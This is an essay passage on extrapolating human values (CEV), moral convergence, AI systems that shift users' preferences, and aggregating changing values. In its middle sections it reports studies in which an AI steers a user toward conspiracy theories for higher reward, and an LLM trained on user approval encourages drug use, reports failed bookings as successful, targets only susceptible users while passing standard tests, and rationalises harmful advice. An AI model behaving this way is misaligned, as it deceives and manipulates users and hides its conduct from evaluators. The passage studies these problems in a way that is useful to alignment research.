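Extrapolating a person's values means consulting a better-informed version of her, and that version may be impossible to construct. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises this objection to theories of what makes a life good for somebody, and it applies to extrapolation too. To judge between two lives, the informed version has to know what living each one is like. For a nun who entered a convent as a girl and has never wanted anything else, not knowing the alternatives is part of what her life is like. A woman who remembers ten years of nightclubs can't experience the convent in that way, however long she stays there.

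A person comparing possible lives could live each one in turn and forget it before the next. But she would have to remember them all at once to compare them, and a nun's contentment may look very different to someone who also remembers being a racing driver. Sobel concludes that there may be no single vantage point from which someone could compare very different lives.

This matters less for ordinary choices, such as whether to take a job in Leeds or one in Bristol, because a person can get a good enough idea of both. It matters much more for a procedure meant to work out whether people would rather stay human or upload their minds, because nobody who had done one could fully recover what it was like to be content with the other.

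Joe Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) raises a different difficulty, which is that you have too many possible idealised selves. You could consult the version of you who knows all the facts, the one who has thought for a thousand years, or the one with a much larger brain. They may disagree, and nothing independent of your attitudes makes one of them the authority. If you choose by your present values, those values determine much of what idealisation was supposed to determine. If you let an idealised self choose, you still have to decide which one to ask.

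Forethought relies partly on this argument and lists choices that come up even within a single procedure, such as how much to trust intuitions when they conflict with a simple theory. Suppose two students accept the principle that you should always do the most good you can, then learn that it requires them to give away nearly everything they earn. One starts giving, while the other decides the principle must be wrong. Neither has made a logical or factual mistake, but after a few hundred decisions like this one they could hold very different views.

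A person might also refuse to obey the idealised self she has chosen. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no justification for putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people would change their plans. The wiser self could try to explain its reasoning, but that might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Yudkowsky describes conclusions that are this hard to explain to one's present self as being at a long "distance".

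CEV lets each person choose how she will reflect when her values are extrapolated. This respects her present attitudes, but two people with the same values could reach very different conclusions because one trusts intuitions and the other trusts theories. A more cautious designer could run many idealisations for each person and use only the conclusions they share. This avoids treating any one idealisation as authoritative, but somebody still has to decide which to include, and the more are included, the fewer conclusions they are likely to share.

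### Growing up farther together

Under CEV, people who "had grown up farther together" influence one another, which seems likely to bring their views closer. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of social influence shows how much closer those views might get.

Suppose Ruth thinks it is never acceptable to edit an embryo's genes, which we can score as 0, and Tom thinks it always is, which we can score as 1. They talk every week. After each conversation, each of them forms a new view by giving a weight of 0.8 to the other's latest view and 0.2 to their own starting view. If *x* is where Ruth settles and *y* is where Tom does, then

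*x* = 0.8*y* + 0.2 × 0

*y* = 0.8*x* + 0.2 × 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *y* = 0.64*y* + 0.2, so *y* is about 0.56 and *x* is about 0.44. They end up much closer than they began, but they never agree, even though each gives the other's opinion four times as much weight as their own original opinion. If each gives the other a weight of *w*, the final gap is (1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*), which is a third when *w* is 0.5 and about 0.05 when *w* is 0.9.

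The gap lasts because Ruth and Tom keep giving weight to their starting views. If each gave the remaining 0.2 to their own latest view instead, the gap would disappear and they would both settle at 0.5. So whether people come to agree depends heavily on what ties them to their starting views. Someone whose caution about genes comes from an anxious temperament may be drawn back to it after every conversation, while someone who picked it up from a magazine probably won't be.

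The views people settle on also depend on how stubborn they are. If Ruth still gives Tom a weight of 0.8 but he gives her only 0.2, she ends at 0.76 and he ends at 0.95. Tom has moved her most of the way to his view without offering a better argument. As in Bisin and Verdier's model of parents, holding a view stubbornly helps it spread.

How much people agree also depends on who talks to whom. Suppose one village is made up of people like Ruth and another of people like Tom. Everyone gives a weight of 0.2 to their starting view, as before, but 0.7 to the views of their own village and only 0.1 to those of the other. The villages settle at 0.25 and 0.75, so half the original gap remains. An AI that simulated humanity growing up together would have to decide how much different groups talk to each other, and that choice would partly determine how much agreement it found.

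The model leaves out reasons. Ruth moves toward Tom only because Tom holds his view, whereas in a real conversation he might tell her something that changes her mind completely and for good. The model also leaves out quarrels, which sometimes push people to more extreme views than they started with. In the model, the final views always lie between the starting ones.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument

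*Convergence and Compromise* discusses whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to an accurate view of what makes a future good and want to bring one about. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such wide agreement is unlikely.

One reason is that people today agree mostly about instrumental goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists of pleasant experiences, and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both support a malaria vaccine. But once technology has cured every disease, the hedonist may want lives of uniform bliss with hardly any desires. The other person may think these lives are worth very little.

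People also agree because of pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may be sincere, but reflection doesn't seem to have started the change.

The spread of liberal values over the past few centuries may have causes other than people converging as they get wiser, according to Forethought. Industrial societies may favour equality because it makes them richer, much as Morris thinks. If so, the trend may not continue once human labour has no economic value. Countries that trade with each other also have an incentive to conform. Luck may also have played a large part, since modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first.

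Even if this progress was real, what drove it may not work for the remaining questions. Disenfranchised people won better treatment largely by demanding it. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. Designers could train digital minds never to complain, whatever their lives were like.

Another reason to doubt that present agreement will last is that nobody has reflected very much yet. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of a Forethought essay, compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but very far apart after a hundred miles. A footnote in the full essay models this as a random walk. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square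 root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart.

A commenter called OscarD objected that Moorhouse's essay represented views as points in two dimensions for no particular reason. Moorhouse agreed that he had chosen two dimensions to suit the diagram, and added that people diverge even faster in higher dimensions.

The walking comparison makes a more important assumption, which is that nothing pulls people back toward a shared view. Suppose two people's views each move one unit up or down a line at random at every step. After a hundred steps, they will typically be about 14 units apart. But if a good argument or a shared instinct also draws each of them a tenth of the way back toward the same point at every step, the typical gap never grows beyond about 3 units, however long they reflect. A weak pull is therefore enough to keep people fairly close,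 and the walking comparison doesn't rule one out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against expecting wide agreement applies whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, moral facts could draw people toward the same view. But the correct view would probably seem alien to most people, because nothing guarantees that it resembles what they already want. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people have a reason not to learn the correct view, just as someone might skip a lecture on charity because she suspects it would convince her. Other philosophers think that a person can accept a moral claim and feel no motive to act on it. In that case, everyone might agree about what is right and still act as before.

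If there are no moral facts independent of our attitudes, there may be nothing to make very different people agree. Suppose that what is good, for you, is whatever you would want after idealised reflection. Even if you and a friend both concluded that the world should contain as much pleasure as possible, you would still have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant, including vast numbers that nobody has had. The essay quotes Derek Parfit's remark that pleasures such as satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. It says that expecting shared human preferences to settle the ranking is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

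MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that either there is almost no convergence between beings with different preferences, or a good share of humans, aliens and AIs would converge because something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, leads them to the same view. They find it less plausible that humans would agree only with each other. If they are right, and CEV does find deep agreement among people, that agreement may have little to do with their being human.

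But the essay sets a much higher standard for agreement than CEV needs. It assumes that the best futures are a very narrow target, so people who agree about nearly everything could each think that the other's ideal future wastes most of the possible value. CEV can act on people's wish not to starve even if they never agree about which pleasures are best. The argument gives strong reason to doubt that reflection would settle everything, but much weaker reason to doubt that it would settle enough to be useful.

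### Replies to the argument

Some commenters on Forethought's essay said they expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. If everyone came to feel this way, people's final wishes would overlap a good deal even if their tastes differed. The essay accepts this in a footnote as a reason to expect some convergence. But it warns that the reflective versions of two people may be so different from their present selves that counting on their goodwill is like a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends forever.

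OscarD suggested that people who are richer, happier and less damaged by their childhoods have more capacity to think about ethics, so prosperity should bring some moral progress by itself. Moorhouse replied that thinking about ethics still has to compete with other ways of spending leisure time, and gave the very rich as an example. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This comparison understates their generosity because they reinvest most of their income. A footnote puts their giving at perhaps 20% to 50% of what they spend. Generosity is only indirect evidence of whether people reflect on ethics, and even weaker evidence of whether they would agree if they did.

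OscarD also suggested that a few people who sincerely look for the right view could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse worried that bad ideas may spread better than good ones. OscarD replied that these people would still have some influence if a view's truth were unrelated to its catchiness, and that the problem would arise only if true views were systematically less catchy. This seems right, but a weak influence may take a very long time to work, and people could lock in their values before it has had much effect.

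In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a companion post by the same authors, Carl Shulman argued that the worlds where people converge matter most. If a great future requires getting many separate things right and people never converge, even a tenfold improvement might only raise the future from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth. If people would converge unless something stopped them, preventing a disaster could secure nearly all of that potential. MacAskill agreed about convergence, though he thought people might be able to make the most difference if a great future depends on only a few things going right. This argument may be a good reason to protect people's chance to reflect, but it doesn't make convergence more likely, so whoever designs an extrapolation procedure still has to plan for what it will do if people don't agree.

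In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse took questions about the series, one reader doubted that society should aim at a destination. The reader compared society to a ship on uncharted water and suggested that, since even MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to miss the ideal island, we should concentrate on improving the ship so that it reliably moves toward better water. This is attractive because people can often agree that a change is an improvement without agreeing on where it should lead. But they don't always agree on what counts as an improvement. Moorhouse notes in the same thread that some people want the future to stay recognisably human in its values, while others think a great future would have to be radically different. Both groups might welcome the same cures for disease and then disagree about the first proposal to redesign human nature.

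### Whether shared values would be true

Even if everyone agreed after reflection, they might do so for reasons unrelated to being right. Street presented this problem in 2006 as a dilemma for moral realists, who have to say how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to be anywhere near the truth. Realists could reply that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths, but a simpler explanation of why people care about their children is that ancestors who cared about theirs left more descendants. This explanation works equally well whether or not those ancestors ought to have cared.

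Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain such arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. If the whole town had taken the pill, everybody would agree, but their agreement would not be evidence that the belief was true. If natural selection gave people their moral beliefs in the way the pill gave you yours, the sixty societies' approval of cooperation is no evidence that cooperation is good.

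The most ambitious version of the argument implies that our values are mistaken beyond repair. Dale and Saad point out that an AI's designers couldn't avoid this problem by telling it to follow whichever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement. They think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so much of what we believe. Some critics also object that debunking arguments would undermine other kinds of belief as well.

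Narrower versions apply only to particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution or the tendency to favour our own species. CEV could take these arguments into account, since learning where a value came from is one way of knowing more. If everyone stopped favouring their own group after learning why they do it, people would agree more. But the commenter who argued with Dearnaley heard the evolutionary explanation of concern for suffering and kept the concern. If half of humanity responded like this commenter and the other half gave the value up, the explanation would create a disagreement.

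Street's own solution is to deny that moral facts are independent of us. As a constructivist, she thinks moral facts are whatever would follow from people's moral attitudes under a certain procedure. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution might have misled us about table manners, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. If morality is similar, shared values don't have to match anything else to count. But then reflective people who still disagree have no further fact to appeal to.

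In 2016, the realist Michael Huemer offered an answer based on history. As Hopster (2019) summarises it in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, values around the world appear to have shifted in a broadly liberal direction, and Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths through intuition. If so, evolved biases don't fully explain people's values, because people have been overcoming them. Hopster argues that antirealists can explain the history better. Nathan Cofnas attributes the shift partly to self-interest, which doesn't track moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks Cofnas's explanation has a gap.

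Huemer's argument has some force against the view that genes alone explain values, since genes change far too slowly to account for the abolition of slavery. It has less force against the view that cultures adapt, because industry and trade could have pushed many countries in the same direction at about the same time. Recent surveys don't support his argument either, since they show regions moving apart on several of the liberal questions. Moral discovery and cultural adaptation lead to different predictions about a world where machines do nearly all the work. If people discovered that slavery is wrong, they should go on thinking so even when equality no longer makes a country richer, but if equality spread because it was profitable, support for it should gradually weaken.

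### What each account predicts about agreement

If selection on genes fixed the values that matter, reflective people should agree about the evolved core, but not necessarily about anything else. In terms of the random walk, shared instincts pull people back only on some questions. A thousand years of thought shouldn't divide people much over whether to feed their children, but their views on how many people there ought to be could drift apart without limit, because evolved intuitions give little guidance on that question. Creatures that evolved differently, such as intelligent animals that never raise their young, needn't share even the core.

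If values are conditional adaptations, agreement depends on where the extrapolator imagines people living. A Swede and a Ghanaian who disagree about divorce might agree if both had spent their lives in the same rich and peaceful country. If both had lived in the same famine, they might also agree, but on a different answer. And if history leaves traces in people's values, as use of the plough seems to have done, imagining everyone in the same circumstances might still not be enough to produce agreement.

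If the feedback-loop account is right, people who reflect separately will tend to drift apart, because each conclusion affects which technologies they adopt, whom they spend time with and which arguments they hear next. People who reflect together may well agree, but they could have agreed on something else. Suppose an AI simulates humanity growing up together and finds that 95% of people come to accept polygamy. It then reruns the simulation with the same people, but they consider divorce first, and 95% come to reject polygamy. Within each run, people's wishes cohere about as well as CEV could require. The AI would have to compare the two runs to discover that the agreement depended on which question came first.

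## AI systems that change the preferences they serve

An AI can change the order in which simulated people consider divorce and polygamy without affecting anyone, but when it talks to real people, it may change their conclusions. If it also learns their preferences from those conversations, it may treat views it helped produce as what they wanted all along.

Other technologies also shape their users' values, but this feedback loop is unusually tight because the same system learns what people want and influences it. A television producer may change how viewers think about marriage, but she finds out slowly and shows everybody the same programme. A chatbot gets a reply within seconds and can say something different to each person. If it is trained to satisfy people, it can succeed either by giving them what they want or by changing their preferences to match what it already provides.

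Even asking people what they want can change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. People also often value an option more after choosing it over another, mostly when their original preference was weak. An AI that learns by offering people choices may therefore create some of the preferences it records.

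### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores that step. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total score over a certain number of steps, called the horizon. When the AI serves a person, the reward function represents what that person wants.

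*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reward function is fixed. In its dynamic-reward model, a person always has some cognitive state θ, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. Given the world's state *s* and the AI's action *a*, a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next pair of *s* and θ. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both. The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so a new reward function doesn't always mean that the person's basic values have changed.

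In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and gives the first showing a score of −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives every later one +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to disliking them.

One natural way to score the AI is to use whatever preferences Bob has at each step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at all *H* steps, its total is

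−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

Suppose the original Bob gives +10 to each step at which the AI leaves him alone. Over two steps, influencing him yields a total of 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI influences him. Over ten steps, they are 800 and 100. The AI steers Bob toward conspiracy theories only because he gives higher rewards once converted.

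Even if the original Bob objected more strongly and scored his conversion at −1,000, the AI would still go ahead at any horizon of thirteen steps or more. He could keep increasing the penalty to prevent this, but the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and there is no obvious rule for deciding which of them is exaggerating. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change, influence is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

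Recommender systems designed to maximise clicks over time use something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, including any wants that earlier recommendations produced.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this example, since the AI would leave him alone at any horizon. But if the designers first measured his preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, then under the same rule, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to win him back if he lost interest. Measuring his preferences again every year might not prevent this individual form of lock-in, because the AI would have kept him wanting conspiracy theories between measurements.

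Acting on initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though he would be unhappy as one. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he comes to hate being a poet. If the AI still follows his original preferences, it will keep encouraging him.

### Eight ways to score the AI

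Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose users can change. Each one goes wrong in some case.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores the objections of earlier selves, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
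| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in, or move the person away from them as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By preferences at each step, as long as they develop just as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
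| Myopic reward | By the current step only | Misses later harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set, and acting on it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

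No planning horizon is safe in every case. Under myopic reward, an AI considers only one step, so it has no reason to change its user's preferences for later gain. But a news site that considers only the next click will choose sensational headlines, even if readers later stop trusting it. A longer horizon would account for that loss of trust, but it would also make slower kinds of influence possible and worthwhile.

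Carroll and colleagues list CEV as an example of privileged reward. One difficulty with CEV is choosing how to extrapolate. Another is that even if an AI knew exactly what people would want on reflection, the actions that best satisfied those wishes might change real people's values, just as serving Derek's ambition made him hate poetry.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows only policies that every possible version of the person thinks are at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among these, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This seems a reasonable way to prevent manipulation, but it would also prevent a lot of teaching. If a girl hates mathematics but would come to love it after a year with an AI tutor, her present self can veto the lessons.

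Carroll and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a cleverer formula could allow the tutor and stop the conspiracy theories. In another of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Her case has exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so a formula that looks only at the scores and how they change must treat the two alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob.

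Bob changed because he came to believe things that are false, and Diana changed because she learned something true about how exercise would make her feel, but the scores don't record this difference.

These examples are deliberately simple and show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The difficulty is more worrying because it remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows people's reward functions and how they change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences are changing.

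### Training on users' approval

Training experiments suggest that systems can learn to exploit people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that already had safety training, to produce replies that would get a thumbs-up instead of a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

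The experiment covered four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a flight but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users asked about politics and preferred a chatbot that agreed with them. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and those who went ahead rated the chatbot higher later in the conversation.

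Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, reporting failed bookings as successful and agreeing with extreme political views. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, which made undecided users take them much more often. This last case is closest to Bob's, because the model's advice changed what the users did and therefore how they rated it. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting isn't realistic.

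They then made the therapy conversations harder to exploit by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from clues in their backgrounds and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This would be easy to miss in practice, because a tester who read 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

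The remedies helped only partly. In the therapy conversations, mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

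No real people took part in this experiment, so it can't show whether anyone's opinions or values would have shifted, or for how long. It does show that the incentive in Bob's example can affect what a real language model learns. Only a few users need to give ratings that reward bad behaviour for this to happen, and some real users probably would.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about real people. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with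 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. It moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

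The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the fourth experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

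AI can change people's opinions, and part of that change lasts. It can also change their behaviour for a short time. The evidence about duration is unusually good, because earlier follow-ups of AI conversations had stopped at one or two months. An effect that lasts for months is also hard to explain as politeness, one of the doubts about the study of cable television. But none of the experiments measured basic values, and people may only have changed their beliefs about what the policies would do.

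The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide, which supports this interpretation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

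These shifts are less reassuring than the ones CEV asks us to imagine, in which people change their views because they know more. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. An extrapolator who saw only that a man's opinion had moved 13 points would have to check the claims he heard to tell whether he had become better informed or been misled.

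The fading is also less reassuring for people who talk to an AI regularly. If the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months by the same proportion each month, it lost about 17% a month. For someone who had a similar conversation about the same proposal every month, the total would approach 74 points if the effects simply added up. The real total is surely lower, since people can shift only so far and get used to the arguments, but the experiments don't show where between 2 and 74 points a regular user would end up.

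### Lock-in through AI feedback

One AI can also talk to millions of people and learn from all of them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could make a whole population settle on the same beliefs and become unable to correct them.

In one model, people try to estimate some quantity, such as how many jobs immigrants take. Each person keeps gathering her own evidence, tells the AI her opinion and gets back a summary of everyone's opinions. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes her opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes more confident in it. The AI then learns this more confident opinion and passes it on to everyone else.

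Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another opinion as much as your own. If there are *N* − 1 people and one AI, then one extra unit of confidence in one person adds λ₁ units to the AI's confidence, and the AI adds λ₁λ₂ units to each person's. After one round trip, the original unit has become

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

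units in total. If this is more than 1, the borrowed confidence multiplies with every round trip, while the evidence people gather for themselves grows only by a steady amount. Chance errors from the early rounds then count for far more than anything people find out later, and the group becomes certain of something false. If the figure is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

For example, suppose there are 100 people and the AI gives each of their opinions a weight of 0.1. If they give the AI's opinion a weight of 0.05, the figure is 0.5 and they reach the truth. If they give it a weight of 0.2, the figure is 2 and they never do. The figure may stay below the threshold even with millions of users because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. People could also still reach the truth if they realised that the AI had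 learned its opinion partly from them.

The model is about beliefs that can be true or false. It applies less directly to basic values, because even without an AI there may be no outside evidence to correct them. But the same double counting could make people more certain of values they had only been inclined towards.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme. On one topic, they began in two camps, but almost all held the same opinion after 200 rounds. The simulation is a useful illustration, but it shows how language models behave when instructed to trust an authority, and real people might lose interest or argue with each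 other.

Qiu and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024) as evidence that interaction with AI can amplify people's biases, but note that the laboratory evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. A change in how people judge images is quite different from a lasting change in what they care about.

To study this outside the laboratory, Qiu and colleagues used records of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in people's messages. They expected variety to start falling faster when OpenAI released a new version trained on more recent human data, because the release would complete another turn of the loop.

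The variety of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data. Among the most active 1% of users, variety was lower after new versions on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Even a clear fall in variety would be hard to interpret. Two women may both ask about abortion when one wants to ban it and the other wants to make it free. People may also have used the new versions for a narrower range of tasks because those versions were especially good at them. The records therefore show that what people talked about changed for at least part of a year, but not that their opinions or basic values became more alike. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure why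 the drops occurred.

### Whether AI could help people reflect

An AI that influences people might also help them work out what they really value. It could tell them facts they didn't know, point out that two of their beliefs conflict, or give them the best argument against their own view. This would be close to the process an AI would imagine under CEV, except that real people would do the reflecting.

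Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity, and abstract values, which they consider relatively persistent. They propose that designers judge an AI by how it affects all of these over time. In their view, the changes should be coherent and based on good information, people should endorse them on reflection, and there should be limits on manipulation.

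There is a little evidence that AI influence can be good for people. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which simple AI agents joined a network of people and encouraged certain pairs to cooperate, after which cooperation rose across the network. People may have cooperated more without coming to value cooperation more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, because it persuades by giving them so much information. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate. Qiu and colleagues think variety may have risen in some cases because users were learning to make better use of what the models could do.

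None of this shows that people reflected better, and a system that claims to help them reflect may not do so. Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Training had rewarded the advice, and the model produced reasons to support it.

Asking people afterwards whether they endorse a change isn't enough either, because the converted Bob would say yes. Asking him beforehand as well would help, if the AI honestly described what it was about to do. The original Bob would refuse, and the AI would leave him alone. This test is less strict than ParetoUD if people can agree in advance to influence they expect to resist at the time. For example, Diana might tell her AI on Sunday to nudge her on Monday evening, whatever she says then.

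But by Monday evening she may have hurt her knee. If the AI holds her to Sunday's instruction, it will make the injury worse, and if it gives in whenever she objects, the instruction was pointless. It would have to ask her why she doesn't want to exercise and then avoid talking her out of a good reason.

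## Aggregating values that keep changing

Diana's AI serves one person and can ask her why she has changed her mind. A procedure that serves a whole town has to combine many people's values, which would be difficult even if those values never changed. Some of those people will also change their minds because of the decisions it produces.

### What aggregation needs when values stand still

Three councillors have to decide what to do with an empty field. The first prefers an orchard, then a playground, then a pond. The second prefers the playground, then the pond, then the orchard. The third prefers the pond, then the orchard, then the playground. Two of the three prefer the orchard to the playground, two prefer the playground to the pond, and two prefer the pond to the orchard. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each councillor's own ranking is consistent.

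In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings into one group ranking avoids this kind of trouble completely. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have, and the group ranking must never run in a circle. If everybody prefers the orchard to the pond, the group must too. The group's order of orchard and pond must depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they put the playground. And there must be no dictator whose preferences always become the group's.

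One response is to collect more than rankings. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's view that we should learn from Arrow's theorem to base social choices on broader information. A ranking shows that a councillor prefers the orchard to the pond, but not whether he would pay a penny or a month's wages for it.

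John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem uses this extra information. It assumes that each person always picks the gamble with the highest expected value on some scale of her own, that the group does the same on a scale of its own, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. The group's scale must then be a weighted sum of the members' scales. If the orchard is worth 3 to Ruth and −2 to Tom, a group that weights them equally values it at +1 and plants it.

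The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Tom counts double, the total is −1 and nobody plants anything. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, so people who disagree about facts as well as values need to settle the facts first.

### Dates, people and weights

When values change, each person supplies many scales instead of one. Harsanyi's sum becomes

*W* = Σ *a*(*i*, *t*) × *u*(*i*, *t*),

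where *u*(*i*, *t*) is how good the outcome is by the standards that person *i* holds at time *t*, and *a*(*i*, *t*) is the weight those standards get. Somebody now has to choose the dates, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a baseline for extrapolation, and also the people and the weights.

Yudkowsky would start CEV from the people alive at the time and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. Future people would then depend on the goodwill of present ones. Including future people directly is difficult because large decisions affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Few people alive today would exist if nobody had invented the railway. A government deciding whether to build a railway therefore has no fixed set of future people whose wishes it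 could take into account.

Parfit also has an example about how much weight to give a person's earlier and later values. A young Russian socialist will inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he does beg her, and she has to decide whether to obey the young man he was or the man he is now.

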